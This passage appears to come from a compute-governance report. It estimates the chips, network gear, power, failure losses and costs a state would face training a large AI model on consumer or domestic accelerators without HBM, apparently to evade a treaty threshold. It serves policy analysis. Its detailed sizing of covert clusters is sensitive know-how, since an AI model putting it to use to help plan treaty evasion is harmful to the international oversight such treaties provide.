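At 2.7 cards for each H200, the frontier target needs almost 400,000 RTX PRO 6000s, about 4,000 times as many cards as the largest cluster in these tests. If every fourfold increase beyond 96 cards reduced utilisation by another 19 percent, it would fall from 59 to about 16 percent.

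That calculation is only an illustration. Puro-2B kept the same small model and the same batch as the cluster grew, so each card had less to do between exchanges. A frontier developer would train a much larger model with larger batches, so each card would have more arithmetic to do while data moved between cards. But the limit on useful batch size becomes severe with hundreds of thousands of cards, and a test on a hundred cards can't reveal problems that only appear in a cluster thousands of times larger.

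The tests also leave out some of the hardest work. MEPipe and Puro-2B both used dense models, so neither tested pretraining with many small experts. None of the graphics-card tests included reinforcement learning, where the penalty from slow memory is largest. A state that only wanted to pretrain a dense model could rely on these results much more than one that wanted to copy a current frontier system.

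### Utilisation by hardware class

The ranges below combine the measurements with the formula. They use BF16 speeds with 32-bit addition and cover whole production runs, so they are lower than the best results from short tests. The chip ratios assume 40 percent for the H200.

| Hardware | Utilisation, treaty target | Chips per H200 | Utilisation, frontier target | Chips per H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
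| RTX PRO 6000 | 25–40% | 3.1–2.0 | 15–30% | 5.2–2.6 |
| RTX 5090 | 20–40% | 9.4–4.7 | 10–20% | 19–9.4 |
| Atlas 350 | 10–30% | 10–3.4 | 10–25% | 10–4.1 |

The top of the treaty range for both Nvidia cards, 40 percent, assumes that they match the H200's utilisation. The RTX 4090s nearly matched the A100s' utilisation on the 13-billion-parameter model. The bottom of each range assumes that the cluster can't overlap its gradient exchange with computation. The RTX 5090's range starts lower because the developer has to split the model into more pieces to fit the card's 32 gigabytes of memory.

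The frontier ranges for these cards are judgements, since nobody has published a run on even a thousand of them. The top of the RTX PRO 6000's range assumes that a frontier cluster could match the original estimate for the treaty run. The bottom is close to the 16 percent from the Puro-2B extrapolation. All the frontier ratios would be a quarter smaller if the H200 cluster also fell to 30 percent at that size.

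The Atlas 350's range is wide mostly because of software. The 34 percent on the tuned Ascend 910C falls to about 26 percent if slower memory makes the run 1.3 times as long, and a dense model might do somewhat better. The untuned 12 percent falls to 8 percent if the run takes 1.6 times as long, but a state is unlikely to start a run of several months without tuning the software. A frontier run would lose more because of its size, but it would also justify much more engineering, so the bottom of the range is the same for both targets.

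The DF1000 has no range because nobody outside the company has reported running anything on it. If a cost estimate has to include the chip, it could use the Atlas 350's range, since both chips would start with new software.

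## From chips to a working cluster: network, power, cooling and failures

A cluster with several times as many chips also needs more supporting equipment. Accelerators usually sit eight to a server, which also contains processors, ordinary memory, fans and network cards. Switches connect the servers, and the building has to power and cool all of it. A failure in any one of these parts can stop the whole run.

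### Counting servers, switches and optical links

Most large clusters use some form of fat tree, also called a Clos network. The lowest tier of switches connects to the servers' network cards, the next tier connects those switches, and so on. In a full fat tree, each tier below the top has as much capacity upwards as downwards, so any chip can send data to any other at full speed. With *L* tiers of switches that have *k* ports each,

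largest cluster = 2 × (*k*/2)^*L* network cards

switches per network card = (2*L* − 1)/*k*

optical modules per network card = 2*L*

An optical module at each end of a fibre converts electrical signals to light and back. Three tiers of switches can connect 65,536 network cards if each switch has 64 ports, or about 524,000 if each has 128. The table assumes 128-port switches and one 400-gigabit network card per accelerator.

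| Accelerators | Servers | Tiers | Switches | Optical modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 146,000 (H200 reference) | 18,250 | 3 | 5,700 | 0.88 million |
| 292,000 (2 times) | 36,500 | 3 | 11,400 | 1.75 million |
| 438,000 (3 times) | 54,750 | 3 | 17,100 | 2.63 million |
| 584,000 (4 times) | 73,000 | 4 | 31,900 | 4.67 million |
| 730,000 (5 times) | 91,250 | 4 | 39,900 | 5.84 million |

The cluster needs more than three tiers of network switches once it grows past a point between three and four times the reference size. A cluster with five times as many chips as the reference therefore needs seven times as many switches.

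Weaker chips don't each need such a fast connection, though. If two RTX PRO 6000s share a network card, 394,000 of them (2.7 per H200) need about 7,700 switches, only a third more than the reference. In the treaty example, each eight-card server would then have four connections instead of one, which would cut its gradient exchange from 5.6 seconds to 1.4.

### Cheaper networks and their limits

Most training runs don't need a full fat-tree network. In *Rail-only*, Wang, Ghobadi and colleagues (2023) calculated the traffic between GPUs when training models of up to a trillion parameters with a standard mix of tensor, pipeline and data parallelism. Over 99 percent of GPU pairs exchanged no data. Tensor parallelism produced over 75 percent of the traffic, all of it inside servers. The rest ran between GPUs in the same position in different servers, such as the third GPU in each.

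One cluster design gives the GPUs at each position their own network, called a rail, and removes the switches that join the rails. For 32,768 to 65,536 GPUs, this is estimated to lower the network's cost by 38 to 77 percent and its power by 37 to 75 percent. The largest savings come where each rail needs two fewer tiers of switches than the full network.

Data moving between rails must first cross the link inside a server. Mixture-of-experts models send a lot of data this way, and the extra step slows the exchange by roughly the network's bandwidth divided by the internal link's bandwidth. The estimated slowdown is 11 percent on an H100 server. It rises to 78 percent with the RTX PRO 6000, which has only 64 gigabytes per second of PCIe bandwidth, compared with 50 for a network card.

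Rail-only networks therefore suit graphics cards mainly when the model is dense. In the treaty example, each server holds one eight-stage pipeline, and its cards exchange gradients only with cards in the same position in other servers. Eight 128-port switches could connect all 99 servers.

DeepSeek has since trained a model on a similar network, described in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). Each of a server's eight GPUs connected to a separate two-tier network. On 2,048 GPUs, DeepSeek-V3 trained at 272.8 billion tokens a day, compared with 272.5 billion on a design that linked the eight networks together. The separate networks could connect up to 16,384 GPUs for about 40 percent less per GPU than a three-tier fat tree.

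Newer designs split each network card's connection among several separate networks. Each switch can then have more, slower ports, so two tiers of switches can connect as many cards as three did. *Multi-Plane HyperX* (Wang, Lei and Dong, 2026) estimates that an eight-way split cuts the number of switches needed to connect 65,536 cards from 5,120 to 3,072 and halves the cost per card. But it needs 2.1 million slow optical modules instead of 393,000 fast ones.

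*RailX* (2025) proposes switches that redirect light without reading the data. These could connect about 200,000 chips, but the capacity between two halves of the cluster would be only 7 percent of a full fat tree's.

Even well-funded developers accept slower links between distant chips. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster that spans several buildings. The links between its zones have less than half the capacity needed for full-speed traffic. Meta keeps each copy of the model in one zone or building, so only the gradient exchange has to cross the slower links.

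Huawei joins far more chips with fast links than Nvidia does. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 chips across 16 racks, using optical links between racks. Epoch AI says any of these chips can send to any other at the full 400 gigabytes per second. Huawei's next system connects 8,192 chips, but a chip can't send to every other chip at full speed. It has direct links to its neighbours, while traffic to distant chips goes through shared links that may be congested. The advertised 1,000 gigabytes per second is how fast a chip can send data into the network, and a distant chip may receive it much more slowly. Huawei has not published the capacity between the system's two halves.

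Huawei's engineers argue that this matters little for training. *UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that splitting layers and sequences across chips produced 97 percent of the traffic in one Huawei model. This traffic can mostly stay between neighbouring chips. In their simulations, the design came within 7 percent of a full fat tree's training speed with 98 percent fewer large switches and 93 percent fewer optical modules. But a frontier run on 600,000 Atlas 350s would need more than 70 such systems joined by an ordinary network, and separate Atlas 350 cards may not have these links.

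### From board power to the electricity meter

Wang, Ghobadi and colleagues count 18 watts per switch port and 9 per optical module. A full fat tree with three tiers therefore uses 144 watts per network card, and one with four tiers uses 198.

Server components other than the GPUs use more power than the network. Nvidia rates its eight-GPU H200 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per GPU. Subtracting the GPU's own 700 watts leaves 575 watts for processors, fans, internal switches and network cards.

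The building also needs power for cooling and loses some in transformers and backup batteries. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the building's total power divided by the power used by its computing equipment. A PUE of 1.3 is plausible for an ordinary data centre, while a new site built for AI might get below 1.2.

With a PUE of 1.3, an H200 in the reference cluster draws 1,845 watts at the meter, 2.6 times its board power. Patel and Nishball estimate that training the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on H100s at 54 percent utilisation takes 3.63 joules per token, which works out to about 1,850 watts per GPU. If their estimate also starts from rated power, as this one does, both would somewhat overstate real consumption.

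These figures imply that the frontier target would use twice the total energy of the reference boards, not 2.6 times, because H100s at 54 percent utilisation finish the work sooner than the reference boards do at 40 percent.

Servers for graphics cards don't need the internal switches that join H200s. The table includes an assumed 300 watts per card for the host and one network connection for every two cards.

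| Watts per chip in a frontier cluster | Board | Host | Network | Cooling and losses | Total | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 700 | 575 | 144 | 426 | 1,845 | 2.6 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 600 | 300 | 72 | 292 | 1,264 | 2.1 |
| RTX 5090 | 575 | 300 | 99 | 292 | 1,266 | 2.2 |
| Atlas 350 | 600 | 300 | 72–99 | 292–300 | 1,264–1,299 | 2.1–2.2 |

If the host used 575 watts for every chip, the RTX PRO 6000's multiplier would be 2.7. A PUE of 1.15 would lower every multiplier by about 12 percent. The DF1000 has no multiplier because its maker has not disclosed its power draw.

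Comparing board power alone overstates the power penalty if the host estimate is right. Replacing each H200 with 2.7 RTX PRO 6000s would raise board power 2.3 times but facility power 1.85 times. The frontier site would then need about 500 megawatts instead of 270.

### How often something breaks

The best-known failure record comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 405B, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) and *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) both cite these figures from Meta's paper. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, 146,000 H200s would have one every 21 minutes, and the 690,000 RTX 5090s needed to match their combined peak speed would have one every 4.4 minutes.

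Newer figures from Meta fall on both sides of the Llama 3 failure rate, so that rate is a reasonable working value. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a job on about 32,000 GPUs, 40 percent fewer than in the Llama 3 run. At that rate, the reference cluster of 146,000 H200s would have one every 34 minutes. They also give a figure of one failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, nearly three times as often as the smaller job's rate predicts, but they call it an estimate in one place and production data in another. At that higher rate, the reference cluster would fail every 12 minutes.

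There seem to be no public failure rates for large clusters of graphics cards. HBM caused 23 percent of the interruptions in the 32,000-GPU job, more than any other single cause, so doing without it removes one source of failures, though GDDR can fail too. Faults in PCIe devices caused another 18 percent, and they could matter more in servers where PCIe carries all the traffic. Manufacturers also don't design gaming cards to run at full load for months.

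Network links also fail. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that a 100,000-GPU cluster would have its first failure within half an hour even if each link lasted five years on average. Links can also slow down without failing. In one study that *MCCL* cites, slowdowns from congestion lasted 72 minutes on average. Healthy chips may have to wait for the slow ones during that time.

### Lost work, restarts and spares

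In ordinary training all the chips work in step, so a single GPU failure can stop the whole job (*MoFa*, 2025). The software has to find the fault, replace the server and restart from the last checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the weights, the optimiser data and the position in the training text. All work since that checkpoint is lost.

Frequent checkpoints reduce the lost work but take time to save. A standard approximation for the best interval is

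time between checkpoints = √(2 × time to save × time between failures)

Suppose each save stops training for 10 seconds. A treaty-sized cluster of 790 RTX PRO 6000s would fail about every 64 hours, so it should save every 36 minutes, and it would lose under 1 percent of its time to saving and repeated work. A frontier cluster of 394,000 would fail every 7.7 minutes, so it should save every 96 seconds, and it would lose about 21 percent of its time.

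Restarts can waste even more time. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting about 98,000 GPUs took up to 10 minutes, even with standby GPUs ready to replace failed ones. That included about 200 seconds to reconnect the GPUs, up from 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs. With a failure every 18 minutes, a 10-minute restart would leave 8 minutes for training, or 44 percent of the time, before subtracting any repeated work. With 394,000 graphics cards, the next failure would usually come before the restart had finished.

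Meta's solution is to divide the GPUs among 10 to 20 copies of the model and restart only the copy in which a GPU fails. That copy fetches the current weights from a healthy one while the others keep training. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the delay per failure to 3 minutes, which would raise effective training time to 80 percent. Tests on 256 GPUs found no significant loss of model quality.

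A state would need very good engineers to match this. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites a case in which setting up communication among just 2,048 GPUs took 1,000 seconds. But *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that ByteDance kept a 9,600-GPU job training for 97 percent of a three-month period. ByteDance described its recovery system in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025).

Spare servers add little to the total. The 394,000-card cluster would have nearly 190 failures a day. If each one put an eight-card server out of service for two days, about 3,000 spare cards, less than 1 percent of the cluster, would be enough. Liao and colleagues include one spare for every 64 chips in a rack. Permanent damage is a bigger problem for a treaty-breaker, who can't return smuggled cards to Nvidia for repair.

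### Errors that don't stop the run

Sometimes a chip returns a wrong result or a memory cell changes its value, and training continues with bad numbers. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta attributed six of the Llama 3 interruptions to such silent corruption, and Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini.

In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, numerical errors caused 37 interruptions, or about one every two days at the job's overall failure rate. Salpekar and colleagues traced all of them to seven servers, but some investigations took days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights in a model with 2 trillion weights suddenly jumped in value by more than ten million.

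Error-correcting memory stores extra bits so that it can repair a single wrong bit and detect some larger errors. The H200 and the RTX PRO 6000 have it. The RTX 5090's memory chips correct some errors internally, but the card probably has weaker protection overall than the other two. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* notes that error correction can still miss errors in several bits at once and doesn't catch mistakes in the arithmetic.

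At the error rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job, 790 cards would have about one numerical error in a 100-day run. If weaker memory made errors ten times as common, they would have one every eight days. Engineers could manage this by keeping old checkpoints and running the same steps twice on suspect servers. But 690,000 RTX 5090s with the same tenfold increase would have more than a hundred errors a day, far too many to investigate one by one.

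### Multipliers and availability by hardware class

Availability is the share of time a cluster spends training:

availability = time between failures / (time between failures + time lost per failure)

The table uses the Llama 3 failure rate and the ranges of chip ratios from the utilisation estimates. The assumed loss per failure is 3 minutes for a frontier cluster, as in Meta's test, and 25 minutes for a treaty-sized cluster, to cover an ordinary restart and repeated work.

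| Hardware | Facility power / board power | Availability, treaty target | Availability, frontier target |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 2.6 | Over 99% | 87% |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 2.1 | 99% | 57–73% |
| RTX 5090 | 2.2 | 98–99% | 27–42% |
| Atlas 350 | 2.1–2.2 | 98–99% | 41–63% |

The frontier figures are probably optimistic. For Meta's 100,000 GPUs, the formula gives 86 percent, but Salpekar and colleagues report 80 percent. The formula also leaves out any further failures during a delay.

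The reference utilisation of 40 percent already partly accounts for failures, so the chip ratio should be multiplied only by the H200's availability divided by the alternative's. Adding chips also causes more failures, so the state would need about 520,000 RTX PRO 6000s, instead of 394,000, to match the reference in 100 days. No number of RTX 5090s could finish in time, because at 3 minutes per failure a single run can never do more work than about a million cards would do without interruptions, and the RTX 5090s would need to do the work of 1.2 million.

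A longer run avoids much of this loss. A 200-day run would need about 207,000 RTX PRO 6000s, 60 percent fewer than a 100-day run.

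## Pricing the hardware and the electricity

Converting chip counts and megawatts into a cost penalty requires a price for each chip. That price can vary with how the state gets the chip, and comparing one kind of price with another can reverse the result.

### Rent, purchase or production

A rental price covers the chip, its share of a server, the building, the electricity and the owner's profit. Rental prices are easy to look up, and they are a good guide to relative cost as long as the prices being compared include the same things. This holds even though a state working in secret probably couldn't rent hundreds of thousands of chips.

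A state that buys or smuggles its chips pays the purchase price, plus any smuggler's premium, and spreads it over the hours of use:

hourly cost = (purchase price − resale value) / hours of use + electricity and upkeep

Five years of nonstop use is 43,800 hours, while a single 100-day run is 2,400. A state that had no other use for the chips and couldn't resell them would therefore pay about 18 times as much per hour for the hardware as one that used them for the full five years. This applies to chips with and without HBM, so it raises the total cost much more than it raises the penalty ratio.

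Production cost is the right basis for pricing the hardware when a state has its own chip industry. It excludes the sellers' profits, which the state would be paying to itself, but includes the cost of making the faulty chips that the factory throws away.

### A price table that mixes two bases

Luo and colleagues published hourly prices in August 2026 to explain why they trained Puro-2B on gaming cards. They list the H200 at $4.00, the RTX PRO 6000 at $1.89 and the RTX 5090 at $0.31. At these prices, a dollar buys 2.7 times as much peak BF16 arithmetic on an RTX 5090 as on an H200.

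The first two prices are rents, while the third is the team's own cost of hardware and electricity, spread over five years. They used it because they found no widely available public rental market for the RTX 5090, which they attributed to Nvidia's licence terms. Unlike a rental price, the $0.31 includes no profit and no allowance for idle hours, since it assumes that the card works every hour for five years.

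It is also unclear what the $0.31 covers. Luo and colleagues say their prices exclude processors, storage and networking, but the figure probably includes at least part of the server. They price an eight-card server at 12,000 yuan ($1,763) a month, and dividing that by eight cards and 720 hours gives the same $0.31. The figure also seems too high for the card alone because it adds up to about $13,000 per card over five years, several times what a gaming card normally sells for.

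Runpod's *Rent a cloud GPU. Any model. Under 30 seconds* lists the H200 at $5.29 an hour, the RTX PRO 6000 at $2.69 and the RTX 5090 at $1.39. At these prices, the RTX PRO 6000 provides the same peak arithmetic per dollar as the H200, and the RTX 5090 provides 19 percent less. Runpod Serverless charges more for the three GPUs, at $6.99, $3.69 and $1.89, but the ratios between the prices are almost the same.

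Using ownership costs for both chips also eliminates the RTX 5090's advantage. If a server with eight H200s costs $300,000 and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, each H200 costs about $1.00 an hour over five years. The RTX 5090, at $0.31 an hour, then provides 31 percent less arithmetic per dollar. The $300,000 is an assumption, but the H200 server would have to cost about $460,000 for the two chips to provide equal arithmetic per dollar, and far more to restore the RTX 5090's 2.7-fold advantage.

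Hourly rents for the same card also vary a lot. Runpod's *Rent NVIDIA RTX Pro 6000 GPUs from $2.69/hr* lists the card at $1.69 in a cheaper tier. Clarifai's *Supported Cloud Instances* lists Amazon's price for a server with eight of these cards as $33.16, or $4.15 per card. A cost ratio based on one price list could easily be wrong by half.

### Break-even utilisation

Peak arithmetic per dollar isn't enough, because the chips reach different shares of their peak. The break-even utilisation is the level at which the alternative chip costs the same per useful FLOP as the reference:

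break-even utilisation = reference utilisation × (alternative price / reference price) × (reference peak / alternative peak)

At the prices from Luo and colleagues, the break-even utilisation for the RTX PRO 6000 is 40% × (1.89 / 4.00) × (989.5 / 503.8), or 37 percent. Above that utilisation, the card is cheaper than the H200. Its cost relative to the H200 is the break-even utilisation divided by its actual utilisation.

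| | RTX PRO 6000 | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even, prices from Luo and colleagues | 37% | 15% |
| Break-even, Runpod prices | 40% | 50% |
| Estimated utilisation, treaty target | 25–40% | 20–40% |
| Cost ratio at Runpod prices, treaty target | 1.0–1.6 | 1.2–2.5 |
| Estimated utilisation, frontier target | 15–30% | 10–20% |
| Cost ratio at Runpod prices, frontier target | 1.3–2.7 | 2.5–5.0 |

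The choice of prices matters most for the RTX 5090. At $0.31 an hour, it would be cheaper than the H200 across the whole treaty range, with a cost ratio between 0.4 and 0.7, but at Runpod's prices it would be more expensive across the whole range.

The frontier ratios leave out failures, which would raise the RTX PRO 6000's ratio by another 20 to 50 percent. The RTX 5090's frontier ratio applies only to a run longer than 100 days.

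The H200 is also no longer the cheapest HBM chip per FLOP. Runpod charges $7.99 for Nvidia's newer B200, which does about 2,250 trillion BF16 operations per second, so it provides 1.5 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the H200. If the comparison used a B200 at the same utilisation, all the ratios in the table would be 1.5 times as high.

### How the penalty can fall below 1

A chip without HBM can be slower and still cost less per useful FLOP, because the price of an HBM chip includes a large profit. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates a chip-level margin of about 80 percent, which implies a price of around $32,000. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, earlier put the H100's gross margin above 85 percent. Some of what a buyer saves by switching to a product with a lower margin is therefore unrelated to memory.

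In the previous generation of gaming cards, for example, the RTX 4090 cluster that Sun and colleagues compared with A100s had a cost ratio of about 0.4. Luo and colleagues, who developed RoundPipe, also put the RTX 4090 at roughly 80 percent cheaper than the A100. They found that it reached at least 76 percent of the A800's speed in fine-tuning, which gives a cost ratio below 0.3 if the A800 costs as much as the A100. The RTX 5090 does worse against the H200 mainly because it takes 4.7 of them to match one H200's peak, compared with 1.9 RTX 4090s for an A100.

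Huawei's 950DT and 950PR use the same processor die, so their prices can be usefully compared. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), which cites Reuters, puts the price of the 950DT above 250,000 yuan ($37,255) in September 2026. The Standard reported that this is about three times the price of a 950PR card, the Atlas 350, which would then cost about $12,400. The Atlas 350 has lower speed and bandwidth, so matching one 950DT would take 1.6 to 1.9 of them. Those cards would cost 0.5 to 0.6 times as much as the 950DT, but the servers, network and power would cost more.

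The price of the 950DT is uncertain. *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026) describes a reported order by DeepSeek for 160,000 of the chips at $2.56 billion, or $16,000 each, while Epoch AI assumes about $20,000 each. If a large buyer paid $16,000 for the 950DT but got no discount on the 950PR, the cost ratio would be 1.2 to 1.5. Discounts on both would bring the ratio back down.

### What it would cost to make the chips

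Production cost removes Nvidia's and Huawei's profits from the comparison. For a chip with HBM,

cost per working chip = (processor dies + memory) / packaging yield + packaging + board

The cost of each processor die is the price of a wafer divided by the number of working dies on it. Packaging yield also matters because one bad joint can waste thousands of dollars of good memory. Manufacturers can't recover the dies and HBM stacks from a package that fails testing, as Epoch AI explains in its B200 estimate.

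The table applies Epoch AI's inputs to the H200 and to a hypothetical version with GDDR. It assumes a $17,000 wafer with 60 percent of the dies working, HBM at $15 per gigabyte, and a packaging yield of 80 percent. It prices GDDR at $5.20 per gigabyte, the late-2025 price of DDR5 (ordinary computer memory) in a TrendForce report listed by GII Research. GDDR may cost more. The $500 for the board is a guess.

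| | H200 | H200 with GDDR |
|---|---|---|
| Processor die | $450 | $450 |
| 141 GB of memory | $2,100 | $730 |
| Parts lost in packaging | $640 | None |
| Advanced packaging | Up to $1,100 | None |
| Board and assembly | $500 | $500 |
| Total | About $4,800 | About $1,700 |

The packaging figure is for the larger B200, so it is probably too high. If packaging cost half as much, the GDDR version would still cost only 40 percent as much to make as the H200. Its memory would slow training by a factor of 1.33 to 1.67, so the chips needed for a given amount of training would cost 50 to 70 percent as much as the H200s needed for the same work.

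That saving covers only the chips. If each chip's share of the servers, network and power supply cost several times as much as the chip itself, the total could still exceed 1.

A state that can't use TSMC also has to pay for low yields. At the defect density in the earlier example, where 70 percent of small phone processors work, about 35 percent of 400-square-millimetre dies would work, compared with 18 percent of 665-square-millimetre dies. Epoch AI thinks this is why Huawei switched from the larger dies in the 910C to the smaller ones in the 950. The change would raise the number of good dies per wafer from about 14 to 50.

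SMIC's wafer prices are not public. At TSMC's price of $17,000 per wafer, the two dies in a 950PR would cost about $680 at a 35 percent yield and $1,190 at 20 percent. SMIC's wafers could cost more because it has to print each layer in more steps, but even at double the price the dies would cost under $2,500. The bigger problem with low yields is that they use up scarce factory capacity. Making 100,000 of these processors would take about 4,000 wafers at a 35 percent yield and 7,000 at 20 percent.

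Memory from a domestic supplier could be very cheap on this basis. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) estimate in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* that CXMT's cost per bit of DDR5 is more than 30 percent above its rivals', yet its gross margin passed 70 percent in early 2026. The memory therefore cost the company less than a third of its selling price. A government could order CXMT to supply a secret programme at cost, but the company would lose the revenue from selling that memory elsewhere. State investors own much of CXMT, so the state would bear part of that loss.

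The cost of one more chip also excludes the cost of building the industry. CXMT made its first annual profit in 2025 but still had accumulated losses of 36.65 billion yuan, or about $5.4 billion. City-owned funds in Hefei paid for about 80 percent of CXMT's first phase and kept investing for nearly a decade. China has already spent that money, but a state without a memory industry would have to start from scratch.

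### The memory shortage of 2026

Demand for AI servers has made all kinds of DRAM scarce. TrendForce found that contract prices for conventional DRAM rose 45 to 50 percent in the last quarter of 2025, according to Evertiq (2026). It forecast a further rise of over 60 percent for server DRAM in the first quarter of 2026, according to StorageNewsletter. CXMT's average selling price rose 63, 68 and 57 percent in three successive quarters, according to Wang and colleagues. Together these increases multiply the price by 4.3, though changes in what the company sold may account for part of the rise.

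LPDDR has stayed expensive even though phone makers want less of it. According to DRAMeXchange, suppliers give priority to AI products, so contract prices were still rising in the third quarter of 2026. GDDR faced less pressure at first because demand softened early in the year, after downward revisions for Nvidia's RTX cards. But TrendForce, in a report listed by GII Research, expects GDDR7 prices to rise throughout the year.

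HBM prices moved later. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) predicted that DDR5 would be more profitable than HBM3E in 2026, and Wang and colleagues confirm that ordinary DRAM now has the higher margin. That advantage probably won't last. TrendForce predicts that HBM contract prices will be several times higher in 2027, according to a headline reposted by NewMaxx in *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026).

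The shortage therefore raised the cost penalty in 2026 and may reduce it in 2027. If the GDDR in the table above doubled in price, the imaginary chip would cost $2,400 to make instead of $1,700. If HBM then tripled in price, the real H200 would cost about $10,000 to make. HBM's price has already begun to climb in China, where it is scarcest. China Economic Review attributes a 20 to 50 percent rise in the 950DT's price within two months to the soaring cost of HBM.

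A buyer can't avoid the shortage by switching to another kind of memory, because all kinds depend on the same factories. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) forecasts that HBM and SOCAMM, a server module made with LPDDR, will take up more capacity and widen the shortage in 2027. Wang and colleagues expect supply to fall short of demand by a high single-digit percentage in 2026 and by about 10 to 15 percent in 2027.

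### What a very large order would do

A frontier cluster of 400,000 RTX PRO 6000s would contain 38 million gigabytes of GDDR. At $10 per gigabyte, roughly double the late-2025 price of DDR5, this memory would cost about $380 million. According to figures from Wang and colleagues, the four largest DRAM makers had combined DRAM revenue of about $170 billion in 2025, so the order would equal about 0.2 percent of that revenue. Similarly, the memory for 600,000 Atlas 350s would cost about $670 million, or 1.3 percent of CXMT's forecast revenue for 2026.

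Orders of this size would hardly change overall DRAM prices, but GDDR is a small part of the market, and its prices could rise noticeably. Large customers have secured part of the supply through long-term agreements, so a new buyer would have to outbid others for the rest. Paying double for the memory would still add only about $1,000 to each RTX PRO 6000.

The supply of finished accelerators is a tighter limit. Those 600,000 Atlas 350s would use 80 percent of the 950PRs that Huawei reportedly planned to ship in 2026, so today's prices are a poor guide to what that many would cost. A run at the treaty threshold would need only 790 RTX PRO 6000s, too few to affect market prices.

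### Electricity per useful FLOP

The electricity cost of a useful FLOP depends on the power at the meter, not the board power alone:

electricity cost per useful FLOP = facility power per chip × tariff / (peak FLOP/s × utilisation)

The speed has to be in FLOP per hour because power is in kilowatts and the tariff is per kilowatt-hour. The table uses the same assumed tariff of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and gives costs per 10^18 useful FLOP, an amount somewhat less than an H200 does in an hour.

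| Chip | Assumed utilisation | Electricity per 10^18 FLOP | Rent per 10^18 FLOP at Runpod prices | Electricity compared with rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 40% | $0.10 | $3.71 | 3% |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 30% | $0.19 | $4.94 | 4% |
| RTX 5090 | 27% | $0.50 | $6.83 | 7% |
| Atlas 350 | 20% | $0.36 | Not available | Not available |

The rent already includes electricity, so the last column shows roughly how much of the rent pays for it. Even at 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would make up only 9 percent of the H200's rent.

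The energy penalty therefore adds little to the cost penalty. If hardware makes up 97 percent of the reference cost, the RTX PRO 6000's energy ratio of about 1.8 contributes 0.05 to the cost ratio, and the RTX 5090's energy ratio of 4.8 contributes 0.14.

Electricity makes up a larger share of the total cost when hardware is cheap and runs for years. It would account for about a third of the $0.31 an hour that Luo and colleagues calculate for their RTX 5090s. But in a single 100-day run, an RTX 5090 would use only about $240 of electricity, which is small compared with the cost of the card and its share of the server.

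Securing enough power capacity is harder than paying the electricity bill. The frontier site with RTX PRO 6000s needs about 500 megawatts, compared with 270 for the reference. Electricity for a 100-day run would cost about $96 million at the assumed tariff, which is little for a government that can afford several hundred thousand accelerators. But the government would first have to find 500 megawatts of spare generating capacity, and the lines and transformers to deliver it to one site.

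## Worked estimates for a frontier run and for a run at a treaty threshold

If every chip reached 40 percent utilisation, the frontier run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would need these clusters:

| Chip | Format | Chips | Board power | Energy at the boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 (reference) | BF16 | 146,000 | 102 MW | 246 GWh |
| RTX PRO 6000 | BF16 | 287,000 | 172 MW | 414 GWh |
| Atlas 350 | BF16 | 371,000 | 223 MW | 534 GWh |
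| RTX 5090 | BF16 | 690,000 | 397 MW | 953 GWh |
| H200 (reference) | FP8 | 73,000 | 51 MW | 123 GWh |
| Ascend 950PR, as announced | FP8 | 145,000 | 87 MW | 208 GWh |
| Atlas 350 | FP8 | 185,000 | 111 MW | 267 GWh |

Huawei hasn't published the 950PR's power, so its row uses the 600 watts that TrendForce reports for the Atlas 350. That card contains the same chip running at a lower speed, and the lower speed alone adds 40,000 chips to the estimate.

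In theory, FP8 halves every chip count without changing the ratios. Real runs gain less than that, so the rest of the estimate uses BF16.

### One correction at a time

The RTX PRO 6000 is the main case. The central estimate starts from the middle of the card's utilisation range for a frontier run (15 to 30 percent) and applies the other corrections one at a time.

| Step | Multiplier | Cards | Cards per H200 |
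|---|---|---|---|
| Equal utilisation of 40 percent | | 287,000 | 2.0 |
| Utilisation of 22.5 percent | 1.78 | 511,000 | 3.5 |
| Heavy use of rollouts | 1.07 | 545,000 | 3.7 |
| Time lost to failures | 1.65 | 899,000 | 6.2 |

The rollout step is small, at 7 percent, because the utilisation estimate already assumes that the H200 waits for memory 20 percent of the time, and this step raises that share to 40 percent. Even 7 percent may be too high, since by this point the cluster has 3.5 cards for every H200, and together those cards have more memory bandwidth than the H200.

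Failures cost far more, because every extra card brings extra failures. Meta's Llama 3 run had one interruption for about every 50,000 chip-hours, a rate that Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, also uses. At 3 minutes per interruption, a cluster of about 1.01 million chips would spend half its time recovering. The number of cards needed is therefore

cards = *w* / (1 − *w* / 1.01 million)

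where *w* is the number of cards that would finish on time if nothing ever failed. The reference utilisation already includes the H200 cluster's own failures, so *w* is 87 percent of 545,000, or about 476,000.

The last two corrections reduce the penalty. Each RTX PRO 6000 draws 1,264 watts at the meter, compared with 1,845 for an H200, so 6.2 times as many cards use 4.2 times the power. At Runpod's prices, an RTX PRO 6000 rents for about half as much as an H200, which lowers the cost ratio to 3.1.

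### Totals for the frontier run

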